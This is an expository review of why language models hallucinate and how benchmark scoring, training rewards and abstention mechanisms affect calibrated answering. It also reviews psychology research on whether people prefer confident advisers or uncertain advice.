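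The minimum also applies only to base models, because developers can later train a model to abstain. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that abstaining doesn't require a very capable model. A small model with no Māori can abstain whenever a question is in Māori. Abstaining is harder for a model with some Māori, because it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

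### Why guessing wins tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a wild guess at a stranger's birthday might earn the point, while abstaining never does. So a model should always guess, however unsure it is. If two models have the same knowledge and only one abstains when unsure, the one that guesses will get the higher score. Students also guess in exams that have no penalty for wrong answers.

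Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests used in popular model rankings and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinated details could get 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error, but every answer would still mislead users who ignored the rating.

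It is less clear how much these tests affect the models. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they don't train the same model under two scoring rules to measure the effect. The incentive is more direct when developers reward reasoning models only for correct final answers, since guessing then earns more than abstaining. Human raters who dislike hedges may add to this incentive.

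### When an answer is worth the risk

The classic remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points (the error penalty) and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (1 + L)

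The value on the right is the correctness threshold. The table shows this threshold for four penalties, and the expected score of the chatbot that is 80% sure of a drug dose.

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | Expected score at 80% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore raised a student's score, on average, only if the chance of being right was above 20%, which is the chance of being right by blind guessing. A student who could rule out even one option did better, on average, by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

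A test can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because they find the incentive easier to understand.

The rule helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its internal confidence is 80%. With a penalty of 3, it will answer because 80% is above the threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

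### Two models, three scoring rules

The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The last three columns of the table show those results rescored with different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
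| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on plain accuracy. It answered 51 more questions out of every 100, which gave it 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good, the newer model is the better choice.

GPT-5-thinking-mini still answered too often for a test with these penalties. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, just under the 50% threshold for L = 1, so it would have scored below zero, which is what a model would get by always abstaining. But neither model was told about any penalty, so it isn't quite fair to criticize them for not accounting for one.

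### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues mainly propose putting the scoring rule in the question. They call such a question an open rubric. Its instructions might be that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the instructions would be to make a best guess. They want to add these instructions to the main tests that developers already use, because special tests of hallucination have attracted little attention.

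With an open rubric, test writers also don't have to settle Rudner's question of how bad a mistake would be, which they can't answer for every user. They only have to choose several penalties and check whether the model adjusts to them.

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SimpleQA. When they stated no rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When they told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score in the first run was due to abstaining rather than to having less knowledge than o4-mini.

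These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered when it was free to abstain, but on only about 9% of the extra questions it answered when it had to attempt nearly everything.

### A consistency check on four models

The researchers next asked whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method that reduces hallucination. A model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and abstains if they don't. In February 2026 the researchers tried this check on four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

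| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's plain accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points, avoiding more than four wrong answers for each right one lost. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

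In the middle column, where there was no penalty, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That is a sensible way to follow the instructions, but it means the columns don't compare exactly the same method. The gains in that column are only one or two points.

When the researchers scored GPT-5 with L = 1 without telling it about the penalty, the check still raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule can change a model's behaviour even without the check. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on about a third of questions by default, gained nine points of accuracy when instructed to guess.

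With penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Fewer than 75% of their answers were therefore right when the penalty was 3, and fewer than 90% when it was 9, even though the question included the threshold. A model with accurate estimates of its chance of being right would not have made this mistake, so the test is a good way to detect overconfidence, even in a model that never states its confidence.

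The experiment was limited to questions with short factual answers, which made agreement between two answers easy to judge. The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between developers fair. The check also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which takes much more computation than a single answer.

### "I would guess"

Real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks for the usual dose of a drug, for example, doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess recklessly when nobody states one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself. They add that it is difficult to decide how harmful different mistakes are.

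They also acknowledge that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstaining omits hedged answers such as "I would guess 5 mg." Suppose a model is 40% sure of the name of a film that a user half remembers. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it should say "I don't know". But most users would rather hear the name with a suitable hedge, because they can look the film up in seconds.

Testing a model at many thresholds partly solves this problem. If a model answers when the threshold is 75% and abstains when it is 90%, its confidence must be somewhere in between. In fact, averaging over every possible threshold gives a version of the Brier score from the first section. Suppose that abstaining earns t points, a wrong answer earns nothing and the model answers whenever its confidence p is above t. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all values of t from 0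 to 1, its score is

py + (1 − p²)/2
= (1 + y)/2 − (p − y)²/2

The first term in the second line rewards right answers. The second term is half the Brier penalty, so the model does best by acting on its real confidence. A test that asked for the model's confidence as a percentage could therefore measure with one question what open rubrics need many questions to measure. But open rubrics also test how a model acts on its confidence, which matters if it gives good percentages when asked but bluffs otherwise.

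### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Developers can also use these scoring rules to train models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used medical exam questions with four options and added a fifth, "I don't know". During training, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining.

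If abstaining earns r points, a model should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows this threshold and the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
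| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The models responded roughly as the formula predicts. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gives no reason to do it, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward rose.

At a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, however, Granite stopped answering altogether. This wasn't the best policy, because at a reward of 0 it had been right on about 70% of the few questions it answered, which is above the 65% threshold. It probably stopped because "I don't know" earned 0.3 points every time, while answering every question would have lost points on average. Once a model always abstains, it gets no feedback on which of its answers would have been right.

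Qwen did better, but abstaining eliminated about as many right answers as wrong ones, 17 of each per 100 questions. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, but the table gives only limited support for this. Compared with the untrained Qwen, which could already choose "I don't know", the models trained with rewards of −0.25 and 0 gave fewer right answers and not clearly fewer wrong ones. The test also had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

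On maths problems without answer options, Granite said "I don't know" only about 3 times in 10,000 before training, so it almost never received the reward for abstaining and never learned to abstain. The researchers then showed it examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the right answers with "I don't know", and repeated the training. It now abstained on 39% of problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Without these examples, the same kind of training had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so the model that abstained gave 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers but also 31 points fewer right ones.

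Random examples may have been part of the problem, because they teach a model to abstain without teaching it when. But the researchers also tried using "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong, and results on the maths problems were even worse. They attribute this to the number of such examples, about 60% of the total. The study shows that a developer can't simply reward "I don't know" and expect a model to use it well, but the models were very small, so it doesn't show that large ones would be affected as much.

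### How a model decides whether to answer

A model might answer when it should abstain because it has no internal sign that anything is wrong, or because such signs affect its answer too little. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in ten open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models a mix of answerable questions, questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing.

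Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", to get a margin. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin correctly predicted about 98% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain.

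The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it gave some indication of which questions the models couldn't answer. But the models still favored answering about 30% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones.

To find out which parts of a model were responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each one. They set the dials to improve the model's decisions, then pushed them all toward on and, separately, toward off. If a part made no difference, its dial moved with the push. Parts that stayed on despite the push toward off were promoting answers, and parts that stayed off despite the push toward on were promoting abstention. Typically, only about 5% of a model's parts mattered.

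A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the parts that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than the parts that promote abstaining. The push towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The push towards abstaining came mostly in the last layers and was often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. When the researchers greatly amplified the parts that promote answering, the models almost never abstained on answerable questions. Amplifying the parts that promote abstaining a thousandfold still didn't stop the models from answering some questions they should have declined.

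Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to use the signals from these parts to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. This fits the previous section's finding that models often contain information about their errors that their answers don't convey.

Most of the improvement came from reducing needless abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The tests seem to have contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, the overall accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions given a hallucinated answer fell only from about 30% to 25%.

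The study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as someone's birthday, the case that Kalai and colleagues' theory explains best. A question's wording or a gap in the passage may show that it is unanswerable. But a question about an obscure person's birthday looks just like one about Einstein's, so the model would have to detect a gap in its own memory.

### How current models score

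Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to giving 1 point for each right answer and a penalty of 1 for each wrong one. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets zero.

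The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. The 36 models that scored zero or below would have done at least as well by refusing every question.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use at the start of November 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

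Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but not the highest score. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The table uses these estimates to show how both models would score under other penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
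| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, which gives more correct ones. Someone who can't should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The last two columns may be unfair to both models, since either might abstain more if told the penalty was high.

Fable 5.1 also shows how a new model can look better just by answering more questions. When Anthropic released it, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy on the older version of the test was 67.2%, the highest so far and up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it also got more questions wrong, so its main score stayed level. With a penalty above 1 for each wrong answer, that score would have fallen.

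Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. A model can have a low rate while answering few questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an Artificial Analysis ranking from before the questions changed. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

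The hallucination rate can also mislead by rising when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions it skipped, it makes no new mistakes, but its rate rises to 22 of 27, or 81%.

The hallucination rate counts towards the company's main ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the overall score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on 1 minus the hallucination rate. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, since a prominent ranking now penalises wrong answers. But the model that learned five more answers would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose about 0.6 for its hallucination rate, so its overall score would fall slightly. Counting wrong answers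 as a share of all questions would avoid this.

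## Do people prefer confident advisers or certain advice?

Even if developers stopped rewarding guesses, a chatbot that admitted doubt might lose users to one that never did. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want", and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes this as the conventional wisdom. The conventional wisdom runs together three claims:

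- People like advisers who seem confident.
- People like advice that admits no uncertainty about the outcome.
- People go on preferring confident advisers after finding out how often they were wrong.

Each could be true without the others. Someone who says "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" gives uncertain advice but may sound completely confident. Someone who says "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" sounds hesitant but names a single outcome.

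### Why confidence looks like knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students believed each had made.

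Price and Stone explain this by a confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. This habit can mislead. Suppose two advisers each say that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. One adviser gave every stock a 70% chance and the other gave every stock 90%. They were right equally often, but the first was calibrated and the second was overconfident by 20 points. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, and saying "50%" about every stock would also have scored 0.25.

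The heuristic is often reasonable, because people who know a subject tend to be surer of their answers. But it works only if speakers sound less sure when they know less. The chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested used almost equally decisive wording whatever their internal confidence, so a user who relied on the heuristic would have credited them with the same knowledge on every question.

### Competing to sound certain

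Advisers paid for their advice have a reason to exploit the heuristic. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up a market in which advisers competed to sell advice to customers who were trying to guess people's weights. According to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on the research, customers could see how confident each adviser was before buying, but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on.

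In a second experiment, Radzevick and Moore paired each customer with a single adviser. The advisers' overconfidence still helped them sell, but they exaggerated less than advisers who had rivals.

The customers' choice may have been reasonable. They could see little except confidence, and buying from the most confident adviser would have made sense if all the advisers had been honest. But when customers choose this way, an honest adviser who is 60% sure loses business to one who is also 60% sure but claims to be 90% sure. Brier worried about the same problem with forecasters.

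Van Zant (2021) studies why advisers deliberately inflate their confidence above the level people show when deciding in private. Van Zant notes that many researchers blame advice seekers for failing to hold overconfident advisers to account. Like advisers, AI companies compete for customers, but the comparison is loose because a chatbot's users can read the whole answer and may judge it by much more than how sure it sounds.

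### After a mistake

Confidence can hurt an adviser's credibility once people see the adviser's errors. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses. Witnesses who had been confident about a mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and the less confident witness could even end up seeming more credible.

This is a sensible way to judge people. Suppose half of all advisers are well calibrated, and the other half are right only 60% of the time when they claim to be 95% sure. An adviser claims to be 95% sure of something and turns out to be wrong. A calibrated adviser would make this mistake 5% of the time and an overconfident one 40% of the time, so the odds are eight to one that the adviser is overconfident. A mistaken claim made with 60% confidence would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because even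 a calibrated adviser gets 40% of such claims wrong.

Sunita Sah and colleagues reported a similar result in 2013. Confident advisers gained credibility if they were accurate and lost it if they were not. But when information about accuracy was missing or cost money, people followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident, which made them less likely to discover errors that would have changed their minds.

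The results from Radzevick and Moore's market were less encouraging. In the later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but according to the press report, their preference for confidence more than offset this. One possible reason is that customers saw each adviser's confidence in every round but had to remember past errors and decide how much they mattered, whereas the error in Tenney's experiments was hard to miss.

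Chatbot users often see no record of how accurate the chatbot has been. Someone who asks for a film title will soon find out whether it was the right film, but someone who asks about the causes of a war may never learn that part of the answer was wrong. The chatbot can then keep the credibility it gained by sounding confident.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

None of these experiments shows that people dislike uncertainty in the advice itself. An adviser who gives more extreme probabilities seems more confident and also makes the outcome seem more certain, so it is hard to tell whether people like the adviser's confidence or the certainty of the advice.

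*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated a preference for confident advisers from a preference for certain advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of basketball or baseball games using advice based on betting markets. The advice was always good, but the researchers varied its wording and asked participants how persuasive it was and how knowledgeable, competent and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table shows the results for each wording.

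| Wording | Rating compared with a plain prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am very confident that…" | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | Same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Not lower |
| "The teams will score between 197 and 217 points" | Not lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
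| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |

People rated advisers lower for saying they weren't sure, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, and they often preferred a probability to a definite prediction. In another study, participants chose between an adviser who made a definite prediction of the winner and one who gave an approximate probability. More than four in five chose the adviser who gave the probability, regardless of which adviser appeared first.

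The result for "probably" is a problem for chatbots, which use words like this when they hedge. People may take a percentage as a sign that the adviser has worked something out, and "probably" as a hunch. But that can't be the whole explanation, because "more likely to win" is no more precise than "probably" and didn't lower the ratings.

In a laboratory study, uncertain advice also did better against certain advice when the stated probability was larger. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist, suggests that people may find a 100% prediction hard to believe. The economist makes population forecasts for local councils, whose planners usually want a single number, and had taken this as a sign that they disliked uncertainty. But planners may want one number because they have to decide how many homes or schools to build. An adviser can give them a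 best guess and a range around it.

### Following a best guess with a range

People can approve of an adviser without taking the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, therefore tested what people do when their earnings depend on the choice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, some people saw only a best guess and others also saw a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the right answer. The last study worked like this:

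1. Each of the 1,959 participants answered ten questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred politics or sports.
2. They estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had given a particular answer. A participant might have guessed that 48 people preferred politics. The right answer was 56.
3. They saw an adviser's best guess next to their own. The adviser might say 56. One group saw only this number. Another group also read that there was a 75% chance that the answer was between 50 and 62, and a third group that there was a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66.
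4. They rated how accurate they thought each guess was, then chose which one to submit. A guess within one of the right answer earned 15 cents, and guesses within three or five earned less.

Participants chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when they saw no interval, 40.6% with the 75% interval and 40.8% with the 95% interval. They also rated the adviser's guesses as slightly more accurate when they saw an interval, although the guesses were the same.

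An interval can persuade people to take advice without making them like the adviser more. A participant who guessed 48 would learn from the 75% interval that the adviser thought this was probably too low. Participants who saw a 75% interval and had guessed outside it chose the adviser's guess 44.8% of the time, compared with 37.1% for those with similar guesses who saw no interval. For participants who had guessed inside it, seeing the interval made no clear difference (23.4% with it, 25.4% without).

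The intervals in this study were also badly calibrated. The researchers randomly set the adviser's best guess to be exactly right or off by 5 or 11 in either direction. Even the widest intervals extended only 10 either side of the best guess, so both the "75%" and the "95%" intervals contained the right answer only about 60% of the time. Participants never learned the right answers, so they couldn't have noticed the poor calibration. The study therefore shows that giving a range makes advice more persuasive, but not that people can recognise a well-calibrated adviser.

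The other studies used sports results and deaths from COVID-19. Here are some of the results for the studies in which people chose between the advice and their own guess:

| What people predicted | Chose the advice, no interval | Chose the advice, with interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball points (Study 2) | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Baseball hits (Study 4) | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits (Study 6) | 31.1% | 35.4% |
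| American football points (Study 9) | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Survey answers (Study 12, 75% interval) | 34.8% | 40.6% |

People followed advice less when it came with an interval in only one of the twelve studies, Study 4, and that difference was small enough to be chance. In seven studies, they followed advice with an interval more, by a statistically significant margin. The typical gain in the sports studies was only about three percentage points, too small to show that people strongly prefer uncertainty. The evidence is much stronger that giving an interval does advisers no harm.

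Giving an interval with a prediction can harm the people being advised. In Study 6, the adviser's predictions were random and participants would have done better with their own, but the interval still made them more likely to choose the adviser's.

### When uncertainty seems justified

Nobody can know the score of a game before it starts, so an adviser who claims to know it isn't very credible. But most questions that people ask chatbots have answers that can be known. A drug has a usual dose, for example, so a user may take a range of possible doses as a sign that the chatbot hasn't looked up the answer.

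In a talk at the University of British Columbia, Rude (2023) asked whether this difference could reconcile the research on overconfident advisers with the research on ranges. People might expect a single figure when they think an expert could know the answer, and a range when they think chance is involved. If so, Gaertig and Simmons's results may overstate how well people would react to a chatbot that gave percentages for facts. Their survey study is only a partial exception. The answers already existed when participants guessed, but an adviser who hadn't seen the survey had an obvious excuse for not knowing them.

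People also differ in what they think confidence means. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether they stop to check an answer that comes easily. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers were more expert. This difference disappeared when the situation suggested that an adviser could be very sure.

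Price and Stone had found what looks like the opposite. In their third experiment, students with a higher "need for cognition" (roughly, enjoyment of thinking) preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly. The two traits are different, since someone can enjoy thinking about stocks without asking whether anyone could be so sure of them. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume that thoughtful users will see through an overconfident chatbot.

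Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied. An adviser could even seem more expert by being less confident on average, as long as the confidence varied more. This is encouraging for System B from the first section, whose confidence varied, unlike System A's constant 70%. But an adviser could also vary its confidence at random, and it isn't clear that people would notice without seeing which answers were right.

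### When scientists admit uncertainty

Some experiments suggest that scientists can admit uncertainty without losing much of the public's trust. Gaertig and Simmons cite a 2016 study by the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, in which people trusted climate projections more when the scientists gave a 90% confidence interval. They also cite a 2020 study by van der Bles and others, which found no evidence that people trusted a scientific source less for giving a numerical range. That study did find a small loss of trust, mostly from vaguer, verbal statements of uncertainty.

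In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans scientists' predictions of how far the sea would rise. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included a best and a worst case. But the gain disappeared when the scientists added that they couldn't quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

People may therefore be more comfortable with doubt when it has clear limits. This would fit most of the wordings in Gaertig and Simmons's earlier studies, since "between 197 and 217 points" limits the doubt and "I am not sure" doesn't. Such a preference would be a problem for honest advisers, who sometimes can't say how far wrong they might be.

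Stating uncertainty doesn't always affect trust. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on AI assistants' memory for users' preferences, cites a 2023 experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in science news made no difference overall. But readers in experiments like this usually hear only from the scientists, so the results can't show how well trust would survive a campaign like the one tobacco companies ran in American newspapers in the 1950s.

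### How people vote on chatbot answers

For AI, some of the best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations on the site from the summer of 2024. It used a language model to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, and compared those judgements with the users' votes.

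Their measure amounts to the number of comparisons in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the number in which it lost, as a share of all comparisons. These are some of the results:

| The answer… | Wins minus losses per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | +17 |
| is longer | +16 |
| is more factually correct | +11 |
| makes more confident statements | +10 |
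| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −5 |
| refuses to answer | −5 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −7 |

These figures are modest. If one answer had been more confident than the other in every comparison, a score of +10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55 times out of 100 and lost 45. Findeis and colleagues found a similar preference for confidence in PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics.

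The votes don't prove that users chose answers because they sounded confident. The language model often rated the same answer as both more confident and more correct, so users may have voted for correct answers that also sounded confident. A model that is weaker on a subject may hedge more and also write a worse answer. The confidence ratings are also rough. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons themselves, and among the pairs where both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time.

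The analysis also doesn't separate an unsure adviser from uncertain advice. "I'm not sure, but I think it's 5 mg" and "There's an 80% chance that it's 5 mg" both admit uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that people would react to them quite differently, but the Arena figures combine them. The distinction matters for training as well as rankings, because developers use votes like these to train models.

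### What users say they want

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study, all participants agreed that it was important to know how sure a chatbot is, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. One took it to mean that an answer was completely faithful to its source, and another that the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. For simple questions, a label such as "high confidence" was often enough.

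Users can want to know which answers are doubtful and still prefer answers that aren't, so asking for confidence information is compatible with voting against answers that admit doubt. The people interviewed were also not the people who voted.

Convenience may matter more than the adviser's confidence or the certainty of the advice. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who used AI to find news. All of them preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, although they knew the answers weren't perfect. For more serious subjects, they still turned to established news outlets. If people choose a chatbot mainly because it is quick, a short statement of doubt might not drive them away, but a long one could.

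A fairer test of preference would give people the same answer in different wordings. Liu and colleagues came closer to this, and their judges usually preferred MetaFaith's answers, so people can prefer answers with more hedging. But much depends on what researchers ask them. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) asked raters to judge which version of an assistant made better use of words for certainty and uncertainty. Raters following that instruction may reward a good hedge that they would find annoying in everyday use.

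Other recent experiments measure trust or acceptance, which are related to preference but not the same:

- In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty made no significant difference to users' confidence in its answers. The averages ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.58 when there was no display.
- According to *Why Bother Me Again?*, a 2024 study by Kim and others found that hedges in the first person lowered people's confidence in a model's answers and their willingness to act on them.
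- In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging an AI partner's mistakes reduced how often people accepted them from 59% to 34%, which is what a good hedge should do.

The result for first-person hedges fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding about advisers who say "I am not sure". But the result doesn't show that those users would have chosen a different chatbot, because a user might trust a hedged answer less and still be glad of the warning.

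There is also little direct evidence about which users prefer which kind of answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* predicts that people with a strong desire for firm answers will want their assistant to hide uncertainty. This is a reasonable guess based on personality research, but the two language model studies the paper draws on didn't measure personality.

Direct evidence on what people would choose is therefore thin. A good experiment would present the same answers in three ways: stated plainly, introduced with "I'm not sure, but", or given with a calibrated percentage. Participants would choose which assistant to keep using, then some would see how often each had been right and choose again. The research on human advisers suggests that "I'm not sure" would do worst at first. It is harder to predict how the percentage would do, because most of that research is about events nobody could have known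 in advance.

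## How training makes models sound sure

Raters' choices have shaped the chatbots people use. If raters dislike hedges even slightly, RLHF can pass that dislike on to the reward model and then to the chatbot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced this effect from raters to users. The study used models from 2023 and earlier, so its figures are now historical.

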